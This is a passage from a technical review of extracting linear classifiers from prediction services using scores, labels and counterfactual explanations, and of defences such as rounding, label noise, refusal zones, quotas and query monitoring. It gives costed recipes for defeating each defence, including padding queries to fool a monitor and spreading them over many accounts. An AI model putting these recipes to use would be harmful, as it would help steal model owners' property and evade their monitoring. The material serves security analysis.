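| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 4)/7 |

Under ℓ1, the service always changes x₃, the feature with the largest weight. A model with weights (1, 3, 4) and bias −3 would give the same answer for the first input. Under ℓ∞, the service changes every feature by the same amount, so the changes reveal the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

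Each counterfactual is still a point on the boundary, and finding such a point from labels alone would take ten or more queries. The three ℓ1 counterfactuals give the equations 0.75w₃ + β = 0, w₁ + 0.25w₃ + β = 0 and w₂ + w₃ + β = 0. Setting w₃ to 4 gives β = −3, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1.

Otto and colleagues prove that d + 1 counterfactuals are enough in the usual case. The first shows the direction in which the service moves inputs, and the attacker uses that direction to choose d more inputs whose counterfactuals are guaranteed to give independent equations. If the first few inputs happen to lie on the boundary, the method can take up to 2d − 1 counterfactuals.

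An attacker can save one query by choosing d inputs at random. If each input has only one nearest point on the boundary, the service moves them all parallel to the same line, so they land at random places on the boundary and give independent equations with probability 1. This also works if the attacker doesn't know which distance the service uses. Fewer than d answers are generally not enough under ℓ1 or ℓ∞, because the boundary could tilt slightly around the known points without changing any answer.

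The paper's example also takes only d counterfactuals. It uses the boundary 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and ℓ∞ distance. The service returns the counterfactuals (2, 1) for (3, 0) and (1, −1) for (−1, 1). Substituting them into a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1 gives 2a₁ + a₂ = 1 and a₁ − a₂ = 1, so the weights are (2, −1)/3. The paper prints (2, 1)/3, which is a sign error.

Its summary table also understates the number of label queries needed. The table gives this number as proportional to log(1/ε) plus the number of digits in the parameters, without the factor d, which is roughly enough to recover one weight. With the factor restored, counterfactuals require fewer queries than labels even under ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

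A refused applicant who gets a single ℓ1 counterfactual can't recover the weights, but can predict some other decisions. The counterfactual (0, 0, 0.75) shows that no weight is larger than w₃. The classifier would therefore refuse any input with |x₁| + |x₂| + x₃ below 0.75 and accept any input with x₃ − |x₁| − |x₂| above 0.75. The applicant can't predict the decision for inputs that meet neither condition.

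### Robust counterfactuals

An applicant who follows a counterfactual exactly ends up on the boundary, where a tiny change could reverse the decision again. A robust counterfactual lies slightly past the boundary. It is the nearest point for which every input within a distance ρ also gets the other decision. With Euclidean distance and ρ = 0.1, the running model's robust counterfactual for the input (0, 0, 0) is (0.329, −0.165, 0.659). The total there is 0.458, compared with 0 on the boundary.

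Otto and colleagues assume that the attacker knows ρ. Their method then needs one robust counterfactual and one label under a smooth distance, or d + 1 of each under ℓ1 or ℓ∞. They conclude that robust counterfactuals add a layer of privacy.

The extra protection is probably smaller than this suggests. Their method uses labels to tell which way the boundary lies from each robust counterfactual, but an attacker doesn't need them for this, because the boundary always lies back towards the input. (For inputs labelled "yes", the formula in their theorem for smooth distances gives a step in the wrong direction.) Under ℓ1, the running model's counterfactuals raise x₃ for every refused input and lower it for every accepted one, so the direction of the change also shows which inputs share a label. The attacker still needs one label to tell which side is positive.

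An attacker may not need to know ρ. Robust counterfactuals for refused inputs all lie on one plane parallel to the boundary, and those for accepted inputs lie on another at the same distance on the opposite side, so the boundary is halfway between the two planes. Under Euclidean distance, one robust counterfactual from each side is enough to find the boundary.

### What real services might return

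The one-query attack assumes that the service returns the exact nearest point, but rounding alone is only a small obstacle. If the running model's first counterfactual is rounded to (0.29, −0.14, 0.57), the recovered weights are in the ratio 2 : −0.97 : 3.93. Starting further from the boundary makes the change longer, so the rounding error is relatively smaller. From (−100, 0, 0), for example, the change is 68 times as long.

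A heuristic search is a bigger obstacle because it may return a point that has the other label but isn't the nearest, and then the change no longer points along w. The two points still have different labels, so the attacker can find the boundary between them by line search. Recovery then takes about as many queries as it does from labels alone. For a linear classifier, the exact nearest point has a simple formula, so a service would use a heuristic mainly if it applied the same software to many kinds of model or had to respect limits on the features.

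Such limits are common because applicants can't act on an explanation that requires them to be younger. Otto and colleagues leave this case open, but an attacker can often work around it. Suppose the service may not change x₂ in its answers and uses Euclidean distance. If the counterfactual for (0, 0, 0) is (0.3, 0, 0.6), then w₃ is twice w₁, but the attacker learns nothing about w₂. The attacker then submits (0, 1, 0), and the service returns (0.4, 1, 0.8). If we scale the weights so that w₁ is 2 and w₃ is 4, the first answer gives a threshold of 3. The second gives 0.8 + w₂ + 3.2 = 3, so w₂ is −1. Each fixed feature therefore requires one more query, provided the attacker can submit different values for it.

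The theorems also don't cover yes/no features, for which a counterfactual reveals much less about the weights. But an attacker who only wants to evade the classifier may not need the weights. If the service measures distance by the number of changed words, the counterfactual for a blocked email is the version that gets through with the fewest changes. Lowd and Meek's spammers needed thousands of queries to approximate this message.

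Some services return a real record as the counterfactual, such as the most similar applicant who was accepted. This record usually lies well beyond the boundary, and the change from the original input to the record doesn't point along w, so it reveals little more about the weights than another labelled example. But Otto and colleagues cite warnings in research from 2023 and 2024 that returning a real record discloses another person's data. Anonymising the record reduces this risk but makes the explanation somewhat worse.

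### Training a copy on counterfactuals

Attackers who don't know how a service generates counterfactuals can still add them to the data they use to train a copy of its model. Oksuz and colleagues report that in 2020 Aïvodji and colleagues reached about 93 per cent agreement on census data with 1,000 queries, knowing only how each feature was distributed on its own.

Treating counterfactuals as ordinary labelled examples can shift the copy's boundary. Suppose a one-feature model accepts inputs of 0.5 or more, and the attacker has a refused input at 0.3 and its counterfactual at 0.5. A training method that puts the boundary midway between the two would place it at 0.4. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) propose ways to correct this shift in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*.

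Wang and colleagues' DualCF (2022) deals with the problem by also asking for the counterfactual of the counterfactual. The two counterfactuals lie close to the boundary on opposite sides, so the copy's boundary has to pass between them. As Otto and colleagues note, Wang and colleagues show experimentally that this works but don't prove how many queries it takes. If the model is linear and the service always overshoots the boundary by the same Euclidean distance, the point halfway between the two counterfactuals lies exactly on the boundary.

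*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares extraction from labels alone with extraction from labels and counterfactuals on seven data sets. The targets were logistic regressions, and the attacker trained a logistic regression on the answers to random queries. The error is the share of held-out inputs on which the copy and target disagree, averaged over 20 runs. The last column below shows how many times more queries the attacker needed without counterfactuals to reach an error of 2 per cent.

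| Data set | Task | Features | Ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Predict income | 68 | more than 25 |
| TREC | Spot questions about numbers | 384 | 40 |
| SST-2 | Classify sentiment | 384 | 200 |
| Civil Comments | Spot toxic comments | 384 | 200 |
| AG News | Spot sports news | 384 | about 5 |
| MNIST | Tell 1 from 7 | 784 | about 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Tell T-shirts from pullovers | 784 | about 10 |

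The ratio was smallest for the three tasks where the target was most accurate. In those tasks, most inputs probably lie far from the boundary, so a rough copy gives them the right label.

The 200-fold reduction in that column is relative to random labels, although the paper's abstract describes it as an improvement over a published attack that uses only labels. Gaikwad tested that attack, ActiveThief, only on ACSIncome. Like adaptive retraining, ActiveThief queries points where the current copy is least certain.

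| Queries | Error, random labels | Error, ActiveThief | Error, labels and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2% | 36.9% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.006% |

At 200 and 1,000 queries, the error with counterfactuals was a third to a sixth of ActiveThief's. Interpolating between the rows suggests that ActiveThief would need a little over twice as many queries to reach the same error, far fewer than 200 times as many.

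Gaikwad's theory predicts that the error falls exponentially with counterfactuals and more slowly with labels for random inputs. The ACSIncome figures support the predicted gap but not the exponential decline, which would divide the error by the same factor for every 100 extra queries. With counterfactuals, each 100 extra queries divided the error by about 3 between 50 and 200 queries, by 1.4 between 200 and 1,000, and by 1.07 after that. Under the theory, labels alone can also do almost as well as counterfactuals for linear classifiers when the inputs are favourably distributed and the attacker chooses them well.

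These experiments greatly understate what the counterfactuals reveal. Each counterfactual was the exact point on the target's boundary nearest to the query under Euclidean distance, moved a tiny step across the boundary. The attacker could have computed the boundary almost perfectly from the first answer, but the copy still had an error of 12.4 per cent after five answers. The results therefore measure how well ordinary training uses counterfactuals.

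Gaikwad also makes generous assumptions about the attacker's access in the four text tasks. The classifier receives 384 numbers that a published language model, MiniLM-L6, computes from the text, and Gaikwad assumes that the attacker uses the same language model. The counterfactual is also a list of 384 numbers, which means nothing to an ordinary user. A service that explained its decisions by returning a changed sentence would reveal less, because few points on the boundary correspond to an actual sentence.

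## What defences change

The attacks described so far assume a service that answers correctly, precisely and without limit. An owner who wants to protect a linear model can make the answers less accurate or less precise, or limit the number of queries, but these changes usually make the service less useful to honest users.

### Rounding the scores

A service that rounds its scores still gives the attacker one equation per query, but with a small error on the right-hand side. Rounding affects the logit most when the score is near 0 or 1. With scores rounded to two decimals, the four queries that recovered the running model give the following logits.

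| Query | Rounded score | Logit | True logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.05 | −2.94 | −3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.27 | −0.99 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.02 | −3.89 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1 |

The solution is w = (1.95, −0.95, 3.94) and β = −2.94, instead of (2, −1, 4) and −3. If each feature is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this copy gives the wrong label on about 0.5 per cent of inputs.

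Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks on softmax models with the probabilities rounded to two, three, four or five decimal places. Rounding to four or five places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still produced far better copies than adaptive retraining on labels alone.

Those attacks used the rounded scores as if they were exact. An attacker can avoid most of the rounding error by finding inputs at which the printed score changes. In the running model, the service prints 0.73 at (0, 0, 1) and 0.74 at (0, 0, 1.01). The change occurs where the true score is 0.735 and the logit is 1.020. Halving the interval seven times locates this point at x₃ = 1.005, which gives the nearly exact equation β + 1.005w₃ = 1.020. The attacker then needs about nine queries per equation instead of one, but rounding puts no fixed limit on the accuracy of the copy.

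Most honest users would hardly notice if a service rounded its probabilities, but people who work with rare events would. For example, if a bank's model gives a $100,000 transfer a fraud probability of 0.003, the expected loss is $300, but a service that rounds to two decimals reports the probability as zero.

### Withholding the scores

If a service rounds its output all the way to a yes or no, an attacker sees only the label. In the label-only attacks, this multiplied the number of queries by about 50 at most, which at 2016 prices added less than $3 to the cost of copying the largest two-class model.

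Honest users may lose more than that, because a lender who sees only "approve" or "refuse" can't set its own cutoff or charge riskier borrowers a higher rate. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest rejecting records with blank fields, but an attacker can copy the scores using only complete records, as explained earlier.

### Flipping labels at random

A service can also give wrong answers on purpose. If it flips each label with a probability of 0.1, a ten-step line search has a 65 per cent chance of receiving at least one wrong label, which sends it into the half of the interval that doesn't contain the boundary. Lowd and Meek's algorithm therefore fails without modification.

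The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With a flip probability of 0.1, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this works for any flip probability ρ below one half. If the attacker repeats a query r times, the chance of a wrong majority is at most

e^(−r(1 − 2ρ)²/8).

An attack that needs q correct labels fails with probability at most q times this. To keep that below α, the attacker needs

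r = 8·ln(q/α)/(1 − 2ρ)² repeats of each query.

The digits model has 64 features and needs 900 correct labels. With ρ at 0.4 and α at 5 per cent, the formula gives 1,960 repeats per query, or 1.8 million queries in total, which would cost $176 on Amazon. The formula gives more repeats than necessary, since by a normal approximation about 360 are enough, which lowers the cost to $32.

Repeating every query also uses more queries than necessary. A search can treat each answer as weak evidence instead of repeating the query until it is sure which half of the interval to discard. With a flip probability of 0.4, one answer raises the probability of the favoured half from 0.5 to 0.6, and the search uses the updated probability to choose its next query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the noise-tolerant version of dimension coupling, which requires the flip probability in advance. At a flip probability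 of 0.4, it recovered the digits model to within a geometric error of 0.0001 using 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65. Without noise, their other algorithm did this for $0.09.

No attacker could use many fewer than 36,546 queries. A label with a 40 per cent chance of being wrong carries only 0.029 bits, so the theoretical minimum for this model rises from 839 queries to about 29,000. But this much noise also gives honest users the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and copying the model still costs less than $4.

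The service could make repeating a query useless by always giving the same answer to the same input. If the features are numeric, an attacker can get around this by changing the last digit of a value each time, which almost never affects the true label. Yes/no features don't allow such small changes, but an attacker can still train a copy on many different inputs, so that the flips largely cancel out.

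Random noise on the scores has the same weakness. Near a score of 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 causes an error of about 0.2 in the logit. Averaging 100 answers reduces that error to 0.02, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.002. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that regression methods tolerate such noise without repeating queries, because they fit all the answers at once. An honest user who needs only one score for one applicant gets the full error.

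### Noise that depends on the input

Most uniform flips fall on easy cases, where the attacker already knows the answer and the honest user needs it to be right. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, who devised the spectral algorithm described earlier, proposed a better-targeted defence in 2014. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe and test it.

The owner trains a distribution of linear classifiers instead of a single classifier. The distribution is a multivariate normal, and the owner uses convex optimisation to choose its mean μ and covariance Σ so that almost any weight vector drawn from it predicts well. For every query, the service draws a new weight vector and uses it to compute the label.

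Suppose the running model has no bias, so that μ = (2, −1, 4), and each weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total for an input x is then normally distributed around μ·x, with a standard deviation of 0.5 times the length of x. The chance of a wrong label rises towards 50 per cent as x approaches the boundary. At (1, 1, 1), the average total is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the label is practically never wrong. At (2, 0, −0.9), the average total is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 1.1, so the label is wrong 36 per cent of the time.

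The defence hurts attackers who search for the boundary, because nearly all their queries end up close to it. The 2014 paper tested the defence on 15 data sets against two older active learning methods. The attackers' error was typically ten times as large as against a fixed model, with or without uniform noise, and the defence did not notably reduce the service's accuracy.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the newer algorithms fail too. At the inputs used by dimension coupling, the service's labels differed from the original model's about half the time on average. At some inputs they differed more than half the time, so a majority vote would give the wrong label, and the attacker can't tell which inputs these are.

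That last obstacle is less serious than it sounds. Because the distribution is symmetric, the most frequent label at any input is the one μ assigns. That label can count as wrong only where μ differs from the separately trained model used for comparison. An attacker who recovers μ has the classifier the service bases its answers on.

A very old method does recover the direction of μ. The attacker draws random inputs of length 1, adds up those labelled positive and subtracts those labelled negative. On average, positive inputs point towards μ and negative inputs point away from it, so both move the sum towards μ, while their contributions in every other direction cancel. Labels near the boundary may be random, but those inputs are almost perpendicular to μ and would have contributed little in its direction anyway.

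Without noise, the geometric error of this method after m queries is roughly √(πd/(2m)), or 0.10 for 64 features and 10,000 queries. Against the defence, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reached an error of about 0.1 with at most 10,000 queries and 0.001 with about 10 million. Their proof requires about 110 million queries for 64 features and an error of 0.1, but they note that the constant can be 100 or 1,000 times smaller in practice. The attacker doesn't need to know the noise level exactly. If the sum is too short, the attacker's guess at the noise level was too low, and they can try a higher one.

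At Amazon's price, the rough copy costs $1 and the precise one $1,000. The defence makes a precise copy thousands of times more expensive, because the number of queries now grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). It does much less against an attacker who only needs the rough copy, which mislabels about 3 per cent of inputs drawn in random directions. The queries are independent, so the attacker can send them in parallel.

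Chandrasekaran and colleagues still call this kind of noise the most promising direction for a defence. Among honest users, it harms the borderline cases, who are the most likely to dispute a decision. A loan applicant just above the cutoff could be refused one day and accepted the next with the same form, which a regulated lender would struggle to justify.

### Differential privacy for the training data

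Differential privacy is a standard way to protect the people in a data set. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of producing any given model by at most a small factor. Training methods for logistic regression usually achieve this by adding random noise.

Differential privacy for the training data doesn't protect the model's parameters. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of a training method that ignores the data and sets every weight and the bias to zero. This method is perfectly private because no record influences the model. The service then returns 0.5 for every input, so each logit is 0, and d + 1 queries recover the all-zero model exactly.

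If the owner makes a model differentially private by adding noise to its weights once, before deployment, the attacker recovers the noisy weights. Customers are paying for the model with those same noisy weights, so the thief loses nothing. The privacy guarantee does still limit what the thief can learn from the extracted model about any individual training record.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest applying the idea to the parameters instead, so that no answer lets an attacker distinguish between two models with slightly different weights. They leave open how this would work and how much noise it would take.

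### Noise in a zone around the boundary

In 2019, Zheng and colleagues proposed a defence along these lines, which they called a boundary differentially private layer. It sits between the model and the user. If an input lies further than a chosen distance from the decision boundary, the layer passes on the true label. Inside that zone, according to *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022), it flips the label with probability

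1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε),

where ε is the privacy parameter, and a smaller ε means more noise.

The noise hides whether two inputs in the zone lie on the same side of the boundary. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives a flip probability of 0.465. Two inputs on the same side then get matching labels with probability 0.5025, and two on opposite sides with probability 0.4975. The ratio of these is e^0.01, as the privacy parameter requires. (The 2022 paper gives the flip probability as 0.48, which doesn't match its own formula.)

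Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on logistic regressions and neural networks trained on the mushroom and census data, with ε = 0.01 and a zone extending 0.125 on each side of the boundary. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) calls the effect very significant, but notes that the extraction rate in the same experiments came close to 90 per cent when the attacker used many queries. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) repeats this figure. Both papers also object that Zheng and colleagues never work out how to set the privacy budget, the total information the service may release. Both papers propose defences of their own, which gave some reason to stress the weaknesses of this one.

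Later attacks did more damage. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, reports that Yan and colleagues broke the layer by flooding the service with queries. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), another survey, says the layer can't protect against a newer extraction attack unless it stores its answers and returns the same one whenever an input is repeated. Without this caching, the attacker can repeat a query and average out the noise. At a flip probability of 0.465, about 1,100 repeats cost 11 cents and give the right label 99 per cent of the time.

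For a linear classifier, even caching probably doesn't help much, because an attacker can work out the boundary from the edges of the zone. With a Euclidean zone of 0.125, a search along x₃ from (0, 0, 0) in the running model finds only "negative" labels up to x₃ = 0.607, random labels from there to 0.893, and only "positive" labels beyond. The boundary is halfway between the two edges, at 0.75.

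The attacker can test whether a point is in the zone by submitting 20 inputs that differ from it only in the last digits. Inside the zone, all 20 labels agree only about once in 250,000 tests. Finding each point on the edge then takes ten halvings, or at most 200 queries. Because the edge of the zone is parallel to the boundary, d points on one edge give the weights, and one point on the other edge gives the bias. For a model with 112 numeric features, that comes to at most 22,600 queries, or $2.26 at Amazon's price.

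This attack relies on a zone with sharp edges and equal width on both sides. An owner could blur the edges by making the flip probability fall gradually with distance. The result would be close to the 2014 defence, and the attacker could go back to adding up random inputs.

Of the two papers from 2020, one adds Gaussian noise to the outputs of regression models and adjusts the privacy budget as queries come in, while the other combines noise with query monitoring. Any scheme that caps the total information released has to restrict heavy users, including legitimate ones such as a lender with thousands of applicants.

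### Refusing to answer

A service can withhold a label instead of giving a wrong one, for instance by sending the case to a human reviewer. Gaikwad analyses two ways to do this when the owner is willing to withhold a fixed share of answers, say 30 per cent. The service can withhold answers at random or for the inputs closest to the decision boundary.

Random refusals barely slow the attacker, who can send a different query instead. If the service refuses 30 per cent of queries, the attacker needs 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many queries. The digits model would take about 1,290 queries instead of 900, and cost 13 cents instead of 9.

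Refusing queries near the boundary can help an attacker, since each refusal reveals that the boundary is close. In the worst case that Gaikwad considers, extraction takes about 1/ε times as many queries under random refusals as under refusals near the boundary. For linear classifiers on well-behaved data, refusals near the boundary give an attacker little extra help, because labels alone are enough to find the boundary quickly. Extraction then takes about the same number of queries under either rule, so neither is much of a defence.

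If the defence refuses queries in a wide zone near the boundary, an attacker who treats a refusal only as a sign that the boundary is near can't locate it more precisely than the width of the zone. Gaikwad notes that searching for the zone's exact edge would get around this limit, but doesn't rely on this because it fails if the width is only approximate.

Refusals near the boundary do work against someone who already knows the model and wants to get just past the boundary. If the running model is a spam filter with a refusal zone of 0.125, the spammer has to lower x₃ by 0.64 to get a definite pass for (1, 1, 1), a change 29 per cent larger than the 0.5 needed without refusals.

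Gaikwad's own test of this effect is weaker evidence than its results suggest. Attackers who knew a logistic regression's boundary tried to get an input near it accepted. They always succeeded when the service refused 30 per cent of queries at random and never succeeded when it refused those near the boundary. But the refusal zone covered every input that the attackers could use, so the second result was certain in advance. The zone also contained about 90 per cent of the records in the test pool, and a real service that sent that share of its cases to a reviewer would have little need for the classifier.

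### Query limits and monitoring

All these defences make individual answers less useful, whereas a quota limits how many answers an attacker can get. None of the six logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues attacked took more than 113 queries. A quota low enough to protect a linear model that returns precise scores would therefore make the service of little use to legitimate customers, such as a lender with more than a hundred applicants to score.

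Raising prices has the same problem. To make theft unprofitable, the d + 1 queries an attacker needs must together cost more than the model is worth. For a model with 112 features worth $10,000, the price would have to be about $88 per query. If the service returns only labels and the attacker needs 5,650 queries, $1.77 per query is enough, but that is still thousands of times what Amazon charged.

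Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. Gaikwad cites a February 2026 case in which Anthropic said three competitors had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts for about 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude, trying to copy its abilities. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. Copying a language model is a very different task, but 670 queries from a single account would be enough to recover a logistic regression with more than 600 features.

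A service might instead look for suspicious queries, since attacks that rely on labels generate inputs near the boundary that don't resemble real records. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared such inputs with training data using Hotelling's test, which checks whether two groups have the same mean. For the census data, 93 inputs from the spectral algorithm were enough to distinguish them from the training data, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. Inputs from dimension coupling were even easier to distinguish.

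They hesitate to recommend rejecting such inputs, since honest customers may also submit unusual cases. The test is also easy to fool. It compares only averages, so an attacker can add harmless queries until the average looks normal.

Attacks that use scores needn't leave any trace, because ordinary records usually provide enough independent equations. A lender who submits 113 real applications and receives 113 precise scores may have everything needed to solve for a model with 112 features, without having sent one unusual query. (With one-hot encoding, complete records determine the scores but not the weights.)

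Some monitors try to measure how much a user could have learned. Kesarwani and colleagues proposed one that continually checks the queries and answers and warns the owner as extraction progresses. The monitoring paper from 2020 criticises it for using a decision tree to stand in for the attacker's copy and for assuming that honest inputs are distributed like the training data. For a logistic regression with precise scores, a better monitor would be trivial to build, since it would only need to count the independent inputs and raise the alarm at d + 1, but it would also raise the alarm for almost every regular customer.

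### Accuracy and secrecy

An owner could also replace the linear model with a different kind of model. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, are harder to extract, but they didn't test this. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention a service that uses a different type of model than the attacker expects, such as a decision tree, and say it is unclear how well their algorithms would work against it. With either change, the owner loses the readable weights that made the linear model attractive. And if the replacement gives nearly the same answers as the linear model did, a linear copy still fits those answers well.

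How well it fits depends on how many answers the defence changes. Suppose the best linear model disagrees with the service on a share ν of ordinary records, and an attacker wants a linear copy that disagrees on a share of at most ν + ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote a result from learning theory that about d(ν + ε)/ε² random records are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table below applies this to a model with 112 features and ε = 1 per cent, again at Amazon's price.

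| Answers changed by the defence | Records needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,200 | $1.12 |
| 2% | 33,600 | $3.36 |
| 10% | 123,200 | $12.32 |
| 40% | 459,200 | $45.92 |

The figures are only orders of magnitude, because the formula also leaves out constants. Even so, they show that the defence would hurt the owner more than the attacker, since getting one answer in ten wrong would drive away many customers and add only about $11 to the attacker's costs.

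The formula covers only the number of records, not the computation. An owner could therefore try to place the wrong answers so that fitting a good copy takes too long. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on noisy labels is hard in general, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that efficient methods with guarantees exist only for certain kinds of noise. Independent flips and redrawn weights don't make fitting hard enough, since simple methods beat both. Such a defence would also have to keep most answers right, and ordinary logistic regression often works well despite a few errors.

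A customer who sends 10,000 real loan applications to an accurate service and keeps the replies has 10,000 correctly labelled examples of the kind of case that matters to a lender. Collecting these examples is within the service's intended use. The customer can then train a copy on them without further queries, so the owner has no later opportunity to detect or block the copying through the service.
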